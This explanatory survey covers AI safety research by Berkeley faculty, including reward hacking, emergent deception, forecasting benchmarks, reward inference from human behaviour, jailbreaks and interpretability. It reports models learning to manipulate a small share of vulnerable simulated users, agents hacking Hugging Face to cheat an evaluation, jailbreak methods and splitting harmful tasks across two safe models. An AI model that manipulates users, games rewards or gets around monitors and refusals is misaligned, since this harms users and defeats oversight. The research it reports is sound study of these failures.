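# AI safety research by UC Berkeley faculty outside the Center for Human-Compatible AI

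## The researchers, their forecasts and their views of AI risk

Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) is the umbrella laboratory for AI faculty and students at the University of California, Berkeley. Several professors in and around BAIR study how AI systems fail and how to make them safer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for this work at the university in 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), but much of Berkeley's safety research happens outside it. Anca Dragan works on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt studies how models fail and how to examine them. Dawn Song studies attacks on AI systems, attacks that people carry out with AI, and attacks by AI systems themselves.

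Dragan is an associate professor on leave at Google DeepMind, where she directs AI safety and alignment. Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a speaker biography from a Singapore conference on AI. He previously worked at OpenAI. He belongs to BAIR and runs Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory he co-founded in 2024. Transluce builds "open, scalable technology for understanding frontier AI systems", according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Song is a professor of computer science and co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence. She came to AI from computer security, where she is the most cited scholar, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*.

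This group overlaps with CHAI. Dragan is one of CHAI's co-principal investigators, and her central question is close to Russell's. She also commented on drafts of several of the Steinhardt essays discussed below.

Engineers train many AI systems to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Nobody can write down everything a designer cares about, so in practice the rule uses a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while failing at the real aim. In *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse*, Steinhardt (2023) gives the example of a neural network given the task of optimising traffic speed on a highway. It blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but made traffic as a whole worse. Instead of writing the rule by hand, researchers can infer it from people's behaviour, but this requires a human model,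 an assumption about how a person's choices reflect their goals.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as running code or using tools, over many steps. In computer security, a zero-day is a software flaw that the developers do not yet know about, and prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent wrongly obeys them.

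### Dragan, Song and the *Science* paper

Dragan states her view of AI risk most plainly in a short answer on *Anca Dragan*, an undated profile page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. She wrote that she was "highly skeptical" that anyone could extrapolate current progress to general AI "anytime soon". But she thought that current methods give designers no good way to avoid negative side effects, and that with capable but narrow tools those side effects could already be catastrophic for society. On this view, a narrow system could do great damage if its objective left out part of what people care about.

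Dragan's later work deals with models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer, as many now do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, argues that overseers can read this text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. It describes the method as imperfect, because some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, and fragile, because a developer's training choices could destroy it. She has since written an essay with her colleague Rohin Shah, *The case for reasoning transparency*, for the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind set up for essays on general AI. The essay's summary line mentions monitoring models for "scheming and deception" and striving to preserve the ability to do so. These concerns differ from the side effects of narrow tools, such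 as a traffic controller blocking on-ramps, which people can see without reading the system's reasoning.

Song's stated concern is security. According to the outline of her current project at Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that funds it, attackers can now exploit flaws in AI-written code or in the behaviour of AI agents at unprecedented scale and speed. She proposes AI that writes a program together with a formal specification of what "secure" means for it and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. Such a proof would rule out whole classes of flaws before anyone deploys the code. However, it would cover only what the specification covers, and agent behaviour is much harder to specify than the behaviour of, say, a file parser.

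Song and Dragan also co-wrote a broader warning, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including the Berkeley professors Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Trevor Darrell. The group warned of large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Because the paper has some two dozen authors, it is weak evidence of how likely any one of them thinks the worst outcome is. Steinhardt did not sign it, but he has published his own probabilities.

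### Steinhardt on deception, drives and catastrophe

In his 2022 essay *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt wrote that he usually reacts to thought experiments about AI risk with intuitive scepticism. He said that some but not all of it fades when he thinks about emergence, meaning qualitative change that comes from increased scale alone, as when a larger model has an ability that smaller ones lacked.

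Steinhardt (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, offers two rules of thumb for predicting emergent abilities. The first is that an ability should eventually appear if it would reduce a model's error on its training data. The second is that complicated strategies should displace simple ones as models grow. His example is step-by-step reasoning, which made small models worse at many tasks because their reasoning introduced mistakes, but made large models better.

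He then applied the rules to deception, which he defined as "fooling or manipulating the supervisor rather than doing the desired task" because this earns at least as much reward. The definition requires no intent on the model's part. A small calculation shows why he thought deception might arrive suddenly. Suppose human raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that the raters miss gets 6.5, and one that they catch gets 1. If p is the chance of escaping detection, deception earns on average

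6.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p,

which exceeds 6 only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A model that could fool its raters 90% of the time would gain nothing from trying, while one that could do so 92% of the time would gain by trying always. Testers could therefore examine a series of improving models, find no blatant deception in any of them, and meet a great deal of it in the next.

Steinhardt added that the real change would be smoother, since some questions make deception easier than others. The scores are also invented, and the threshold depends on them. If raters gave caught deception a 4, the threshold would drop to 80%. Harsher penalties thus delay deception, but they also mean that a model is already very good at it when it first deceives.

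His other worry in that essay was optimisation, meaning choosing actions from a wide range of possibilities by their long-term consequences. A wider range includes more ways to hack a reward. He argued that a model trained only to predict the next word might still learn to optimise, because people who make plans wrote the training text, and a model predicts their words better if it can represent their plans. He thought it more than 50% likely that emergent deception and emergent optimisation would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

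Later in 2023 Steinhardt combined these ideas in the concept of an unwanted drive, a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes toward an outcome nobody asked for. A chatbot that makes up a fact shows an unwanted behaviour, but it shows a drive if it keeps insisting on the fact and tries to persuade the user. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot did this in early 2023, when it tried to convince a user that the year was still 2022. Steinhardt expected most drives to limit themselves, since one that took over a model's behaviour would lower the model's reward in training. But he thought a drive might escape this limit if it was useful so consistently that training never restrained it, or if it was active so rarely that training hardly affected it. An unlimited drive in a very capable system is dangerous because money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal.

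Misuse makes this worse. Someone who builds an AI system for a cyberattack is training it toward aggressive ends and is probably not a careful developer, so the system could acquire a general tendency to copy itself and infect new targets well beyond the first one. Steinhardt expected some of the largest risks to come from this combination, because he thought it likely, though not certain, that people who worked hard at it could keep unwanted drives under control, which leaves more of the danger with those who do not try.

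For an overall estimate, Steinhardt (2023) compiled historical wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 0.02 a year. Frequency fell roughly in proportion to severity, so a catastrophe that kills 10% should occur about 0.002 times a year, which gives a 5% chance over 25 years. He said he personally expected AI to add another 10 percentage points.

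The 5% is an extrapolation from a small sample, but anyone can check it. The additional 10 percentage points are a judgement, not a result calculated from the historical data. Steinhardt used those data to list what past catastrophes had in common, then compared AI with that list. Ordinary technology has a good record, since none of the many things people have invented since 1500 directly caused a disaster on this scale. Things that copy themselves, such as pathogens, have a bad record, and so do groups that coordinate. Steinhardt also reviewed evidence on the extinction of some 34% of mammal species between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate. It indicated that human hunting was the main cause and that a changing climate contributed. Most predators do not exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and a predator starves when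 its food runs out. But humans arrived among animals that had no defences against them, ate many species, and hunted in coordinated groups with tools. Steinhardt noted that AI can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, and that hardly any earlier technology could do all three.

### Michael Jordan's objection

Michael I. Jordan, a Berkeley statistician and computer scientist who helped shape modern machine learning, argued in *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018) that attention should go elsewhere. He began with an ultrasound scan from his wife's pregnancy. It showed white spots around the fetus's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that these meant a 1 in 20 chance of Down syndrome. The test that would settle the question had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that researchers in Britain had derived the 1 in 20 figure a decade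 earlier on machines with coarser images, and that on the newer machine the spots were quite possibly just noise. When he told the geneticist, she said that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived.

The danger in the story came not from an intelligent machine but from a number carried from one setting to another without any record of how people had arrived at it. Jordan thought this kind of thing happened in hospitals every day. He believed the world lacked an engineering discipline for large systems of data, computation and people, comparable to civil engineering, and that building a humanlike AI was neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Self-driving cars, for instance, would eventually need something closer to air traffic control than to a humanlike driver in every vehicle. He also thought that humanlike AI was very far away and that excitement about it drew attention from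 harms already happening.

The engineering argument is close to Dragan's early statement about narrow tools. The argument about distance, unlike the engineering argument, depends on how fast AI improves, so the record of forecasts is useful in assessing it.

### Forecasts against results

Steinhardt has long argued that the field should measure progress before its effects become obvious. In a 2021 interview with Imbue, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he compared the problem to climate change, where regular heat waves and fires eventually convince people, but one would want to have acted earlier, based on subtler measurements.

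That summer his research group set up a contest with prize money on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn more for more accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks, or standard tests, as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests came from his own group: MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to physics. In August 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU.

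Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the results were 50.3% and 68%. The forecasters had thought results this high very unlikely. Progress on a video-recognition test was also somewhat faster than they expected. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on the one test of robustness, which used images that an attacker had altered. AI was therefore more capable and less resistant to attack than the forecasters expected, and both differences are bad for safety.

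Part of the error came from bad luck or the forecasting tool. The record MATH score came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but Eli Lifland, who took part, estimated that without this limit he would still have had a 90% chance of placing the true score above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a separate prediction without the limit. They put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, four years later. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH, and that scores on an earlier language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% in the year after its release. A forecaster who had looked at how scores on new benchmarks usually change would have given a jump a higher probability.

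Steinhardt acknowledged that he had also been wrong, having thought the forecasts for MATH too bold. He guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse, although no such researchers had registered predictions that could confirm this. By his second annual review, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), he was registering his own forecasts.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that people tend to picture the future as the present with a few reasonable improvements, and that in a fast-moving field they do better to measure the rate of progress and project it forward. He used this method to forecast that a hypothetical language model of 2030 would be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics. He estimated that it would process words about five times as fast as a person thinks, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. Its owner could also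 run enormous numbers of copies on the computers used to train it.

Steinhardt based his estimate of the number of copies on GPT-3, whose training used enough computation to run the model for some 3,400 years of work at human speed. He projected that training runs would be about 33,000 times as large by 2030. Under the best-known rule for dividing computing power between model size and data, the ratio of training computation to running computation grows with the square root of that increase, or about 180-fold. Multiplying 3,400 years by 180, and by another four because GPT-3 was about four times larger than was efficient, gives about 2.5 million years. He lowered this to 1.8 million to allow for a shortage of training text, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, the copies could finish the work in 2.4 months.

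Three years before 2030, several of these predictions already look cautious. The median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was then 2028, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Steinhardt gave even odds that the 2030 model would beat the median member of a university mathematics department at proving theorems from a combinatorics journal. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Epoch AI's review of a restricted Anthropic model, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws and a less certain gain in finding them.

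Steinhardt expected limited autonomy to be the main constraint. His "very rough" guess was that a model in 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models now complete half of its software-related tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. That is more than three working days, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year. The two measures differ, since a model that succeeds half the time still needs a lot of checking. Even so, a reader who objected in 2023 that a system able to run reliably for a day would soon run for weeks or months looks closer to right than Steinhardt so far. Steinhardt's expectation that people would still direct the research has held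 up better. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Forecasters who know this history still underestimate AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that, by early March, its author's mid-January prediction about software time horizons for the year was clearly too conservative.

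### Machines as forecasters

Steinhardt also hoped that AI could help with the forecasting itself. In 2022 his group released Autocast, a benchmark for training models to predict events. At the time, models did far worse on it than people. In February 2024 Steinhardt posted *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* with Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Chen Yueh-Han. Their system searches for news articles about a question, has a language model reason about them and estimate a probability several times, and combines the estimates. They tested it on questions that forecasting platforms had published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read the outcomes.

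The paper measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149. The crowd forecast averages many competitive forecasters and usually beats most of them, so the system was closer to an ordinary good forecaster than the gap suggests.

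Top human forecasters stayed ahead of AI models for a while. Ben Wilson and John Bash of Metaculus described a contest in which professionals clearly beat the bots, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models of mid-2025 forecast about as well as the average person on a forecasting site, but worse than experts. Since then models have gained about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, according to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, and good software around a model improves its forecasts by roughly as much as another nine months of progress. The winning bots mostly use the same methods as Halawi and colleagues. 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts, and bots that used more research services tended to score higher.

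Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from December 2026, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead was 20 points.

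## Dragan: inferring what people want from what they do

Reward functions go wrong largely because people are bad at saying what they want. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, cited King Midas as an early warning of this problem. She proposed that a robot should stay uncertain about its objective and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. The designer's behaviour counts too, so even a hand-written reward function is evidence of the objective, not a definitive statement of it.

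Suppose a designer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and gravel, but the real site also has dangerous terrain the designer never considered. Dragan and her colleagues model how likely a designer would be to write that function under each possible true aim, given the places the designer had in mind. Because none of those places had the dangerous terrain, the function is equally likely whether or not the true aim penalises it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about that terrain and can go around it. Dragan reported that this method reduced reward hacking and harmful side effects, even when the robot could not observe the dangerous terrain directly.

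### Behaviour as a choice

Researchers had built separate methods for learning from demonstrations, from comparisons between two robot movements, and from physical corrections. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers all three. It treats whatever a person does as a choice, and it requires a list of what the person could have done instead and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour.

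A person who presses a robot's off switch could have done nothing and let the robot complete its movement. Pressing the switch makes the robot stop partway and stand still. The press is therefore evidence that the person prefers the interrupted movement to the completed one, and the robot can use this evidence to avoid the same mistake later. Dragan had worked on related ideas with Russell at CHAI, in papers on the off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

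The list of alternatives matters for language too. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Even the state of a room can be evidence of what people want. If a carpet lies across the shortest route and nobody has walked on it, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose.

The formula for how people choose is

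P(choice | goal) ∝ exp(β × reward of the choice under that goal).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by the total over all the options turns the results into probabilities. The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. The robot then updates its estimate of the goal by Bayes' rule:

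P(goal | choice) ∝ P(choice | goal) × P(goal).

For example, suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and a person pushes the arm lower. If the person wants the cup kept low, pushing is worth 1 and not pushing is worth 0; otherwise, the values are reversed. The chance of a push is e^β/(e^β + 1) in the first case and 1/(e^β + 1) in the second. If the robot starts from even odds, one push raises the probability that the person wants the cup kept low to 73% with β = 1 and to 95% with β = 3.

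The value of β in the robot's software does not change how consistent the person is. Someone whose true β is 1 will push the wrong way 27% of the time, but a robot programmed with a β of 3 assigns that mistake a probability below 5%. After a second, independent push in the same direction, the robot is 99.8% confident that the person wants to go that way, when it should be 88% confident. A robot that overestimates people's consistency thus becomes overconfident, and more evidence of the same kind increases its overconfidence.

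The formula also makes it easy to combine different kinds of evidence, because the robot can multiply their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues used the formula to work out which kind of feedback to ask for. In their tests, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot had little information about the goal, and comparisons were more informative later, for fine-tuning. But the robot has to guess which alternatives a person considered. If someone did not push the arm because their hands were full, a robot that assumes they could have pushed will wrongly count this as approval.

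### Machines that affect people

People also draw conclusions from what robots do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles standing side by side, the predictable movement is an efficient reach, but the start of that reach might fit either bottle. A legible reach for the right-hand bottle swings further right than necessary. The experiments supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict, and people identified the goal sooner when the arm exaggerated its path.

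In another experiment that Dragan described, 234 people recruited online worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of targets by a short route. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, a second replanned whenever the person reached a target, and a third inferred where the person was heading and replanned before they arrived. Teams finished faster with the second version than with the first, and faster still with the third.

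Planning is harder for a car that shares the road with human drivers, because the drivers have aims of their own. Conventional planning software predicts where other cars will go and keeps out of their way, which can leave the car unable to merge onto a highway or stuck at a four-way stop. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that instead models how a driver would respond to it. The researchers first inferred a reward function for human drivers from examples of driving. The software uses this function to compute the driver's best response to each plan available to the car, then selects the plan with the best result for the car given that response. The car carries out the first step and plans again.

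The new method made the car merge ahead of a human driver, relying on the driver to brake, whereas the older method made it merge behind. The new method also made the car block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and back up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these maneuvers. The calculation produced them because they changed what the driver did.

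The researchers tested the method with people driving alongside the autonomous car in a simulator, and compared it with a version that treated the person as a moving obstacle. The car earned significantly more reward with the new method, and drivers changed their behaviour in the ways the car had planned. This is good evidence that a car can influence drivers on purpose. But the researchers measured success by the car's own reward, so the result doesn't show whether drivers were safer or liked being steered.

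A car that cuts in and expects the driver behind to brake also depends on that driver paying attention. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the car test this first by edging towards the other driver's lane. An attentive driver will brake in response, while a distracted one will carry on. The car estimated drivers' styles much better this way than by watching passively.

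### When the human model is wrong

All of this depends on the human model, and people differ from the standard one in many ways. They overvalue immediate rewards and overestimate their control over chance events. They also behave differently when they are teaching, as when a gymnastics coach exaggerates a movement for a pupil. Their habits can also differ from what they want. People who compared driving styles in a simulator tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, which they mistook for their own. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with a bad enough human model could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

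Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational behaviour sometimes helps a robot infer what a person wants, provided that the robot's model includes that type of irrationality. Inference suffered when the robot wrongly assumed the standard model, and this effect was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks towards a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to plan for. A robot that assumes ordinary foresight concludes that the distant reward is not worth much.

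No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the reward inferred from it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the distortion can be severe. When actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observations, true human behaviour could be almost identical to the model and the squared error in the inferred reward could still be more than half the largest possible.

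For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden preference determines whether they like low or high numbers. They pick 1, so an observer infers that they like high numbers. But suppose people who like low numbers also wildly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this quirk hardly changes their behaviour overall, so a model that omits it is nearly right. An observer using that model would still conclude that a person who likes low numbers likes high ones.

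This example places the quirk exactly where the observation falls, which real biases are unlikely to do. Hong and colleagues proved a much better result for behaviour that is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive does not become attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. If both the person and the model satisfy the condition, then

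average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model.

Here c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error, so work on better human models is worthwhile.

The condition can fail even in simple tasks. The researchers built a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. The guarantee can also be weak. For people who misjudge how the world works, the limit includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. The grid experiments used a γ of 0.98, which makes that factor 2,500.

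The experiments are therefore more encouraging than the formula alone. In three simulated grids, a distant goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping place 1 and lava 0. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or overvalued nearby rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than in proportion to the error in the model.

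The team also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how they played. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed near-perfect play would put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers changed the observer's model of the player from near-perfect play towards an imitation of the 10 people, the error in the inferred position shrank, with no sudden failures.

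That is a favourable test, since there was only one number to infer and the model moved straight towards the right answer. The guarantee covers the inferred reward but not the robot's behaviour, because in some environments a small error in the reward can change behaviour a lot. Hong and colleagues warned that someone who relied on the guarantee when its condition did not hold could get a catastrophically bad result without knowing it.

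### Language models that learn to manipulate

Developers use the same choice formula to train chatbots. They ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward function to the replies. Some also want to train directly on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up. The model could then learn to change the feedback instead of improving its answers, much as the car learned to change what drivers did.

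In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll, Dragan and others trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users in realistic chatbot scenarios. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

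Manipulation that targets only a few users is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a model manipulates every one of them, a reviewer who reads the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users still has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Williams and Carroll tested two remedies, continuing safety training alongside the user feedback and having another language model filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out a small minority without anyone intending it, but because the users were simulated, it cannot show how often real people would reward manipulation.

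### Limiting reward hacking

A thumbs up is a reasonable proxy for a good answer in most conversations, but it fails when training pushes a model towards conversations where a thumbs up no longer indicates a good answer. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) built a general definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They start from a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimises such a proxy and achieves less true reward than the base policy.

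Their traffic example resembles the controller that blocked the on-ramps. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a system trained to raise average speed did so in a way that left commuters worse off than typical human driving does.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

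true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)],

where D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new system's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. The reasoning is that the proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is unrelated to it. A system can earn reward from the remainder only by moving away from the base policy's usual situations, and D limits how much it can earn that way.

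Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the system raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If D is 4, the formula allows it to fall by up to 0.25. This suggests penalising D during training. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions instead, but small changes of that kind can add up to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty was better at preventing reward hacking in four realistic settings, including language models trained on human feedback.

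However, nobody can calculate r exactly without knowing the true reward, which the designer was unable to write down. The definition also concerns averages. If a chatbot served 98% of its users better than the model it replaced but manipulated the other 2%, it might still earn more true reward, depending on how heavily that reward counted the harm. Its behavior would then not count as reward hacking.

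Dragan's later work at Google DeepMind, on monitoring models' written reasoning, could help to catch misbehaviour that an average hides.

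## Steinhardt: how models fail and how to examine them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's penalty limits how far a system strays from familiar behaviour, but more capable systems can find more ways to stray. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how the true reward changes as capability grows. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They then trained agents of different abilities, for example by changing the size of the neural network or the length of training. The more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

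In one traffic task, a version of the blocked on-ramp, a network drove a car that was joining a highway. The proxy for a short average journey was again a high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, because merging would slow the many cars already on the highway. For example, suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stays put, the other 20 drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. Average speed rises to 23.8 metres per second, even with the stationary car counted as zero. But if that car needs ten minutes to get through, the average journey lengthens to 67 seconds.

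The switch from merging to stopping came abruptly as the networks grew, so a developer who had tested only the smaller ones would have had no warning. Steinhardt later predicted the same kind of jump in deception, because he calculated that a model gains nothing from lying until it is very good at it. Pan and his colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing a new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted one, but the best detector varied from task to task.

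The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so their experiments cannot show how often real reward functions have them. More recent evidence comes from deployed systems. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) calls reward hacking a growing problem with AI agents. Its leading example is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation.

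### Where safety training falls short

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of these failures. Nika Haghtalab is a Berkeley computer scientist who works on learning theory.

One cause is conflict between training goals. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A single answer usually satisfies all three goals, but a user can write a request for which the safe answer scores badly on the other two. The other cause is that safety training uses a much smaller set of examples than the wide range of text from which the model learns its abilities. As a result, the model can understand some requests that it has not learned to refuse.

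The researchers used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. The attacks succeeded on every request in a collection drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Success rates against 2023 models don't show how well current ones resist attack, but the diagnosis still implies that making a model larger does not remove the conflict between goals. It can also widen the gap in coverage, because the model gains abilities that its safety examples don't cover. Wei and his colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

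Even a model that always refused correctly could contribute to harm. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied what someone could do with two models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and another that refuses less but is too weak to do much damage. Each passes a safety test on its own, but together they could complete harmful tasks that neither could manage alone. Such a task can often be split into difficult parts that look harmless, which the capable model will do, and easy harmful parts, which the weaker model can do. In one test involving insecure code, the combination succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 3%.

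The capable model in these experiments never produced anything objectionable, so it is not clear that more safety training would have helped. Developers usually decide whether to release a model by testing it in isolation. The result implies that they should also consider what the model adds to those already available, and that this can change after release as others publish new models.

### From hand analysis to trained examiners

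These studies all judge a model by its behaviour, but Steinhardt has also studied how models work internally. In 2022 he and a group led by Kevin Wang and Alexandre Variengien published *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", and the model nearly always rated the correct name as more likely than the other one.

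GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. The team replaced the output of individual heads with an average taken over similar sentences and checked whether the model still favoured the right name. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to suppress "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. With only these heads working normally, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name.

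It was the most detailed account of a natural language behaviour that anyone had produced, though it explained only one grammatical pattern in a model with about 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that had been nearly inactive took over. Someone who switches off a component and sees little change could therefore wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

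Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt tried a more general approach the same year in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Dan Klein leads research on natural language processing at Berkeley. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even when it outputs something false, and to do it without labelled answers. They took a yes-or-no question, wrote one statement with each answer, and recorded the model's activations for both. Then they trained a small probe to turn each set of activations into a probability, p₁ for "yes" and p₂ for "no", by minimising

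(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything scores 0 on the first term but 0.25 on the second, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01 on the second. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the researchers used prompts that led a model to answer wrongly.

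The method can mistake other properties for truth, because they also hold for one statement and not for its opposite. One example is whether a certain politician would agree with the statement. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that a probe can score perfectly on the formula by tracking an arbitrary feature. When they added irrelevant words to the text, the method often detected those words instead of the answer.

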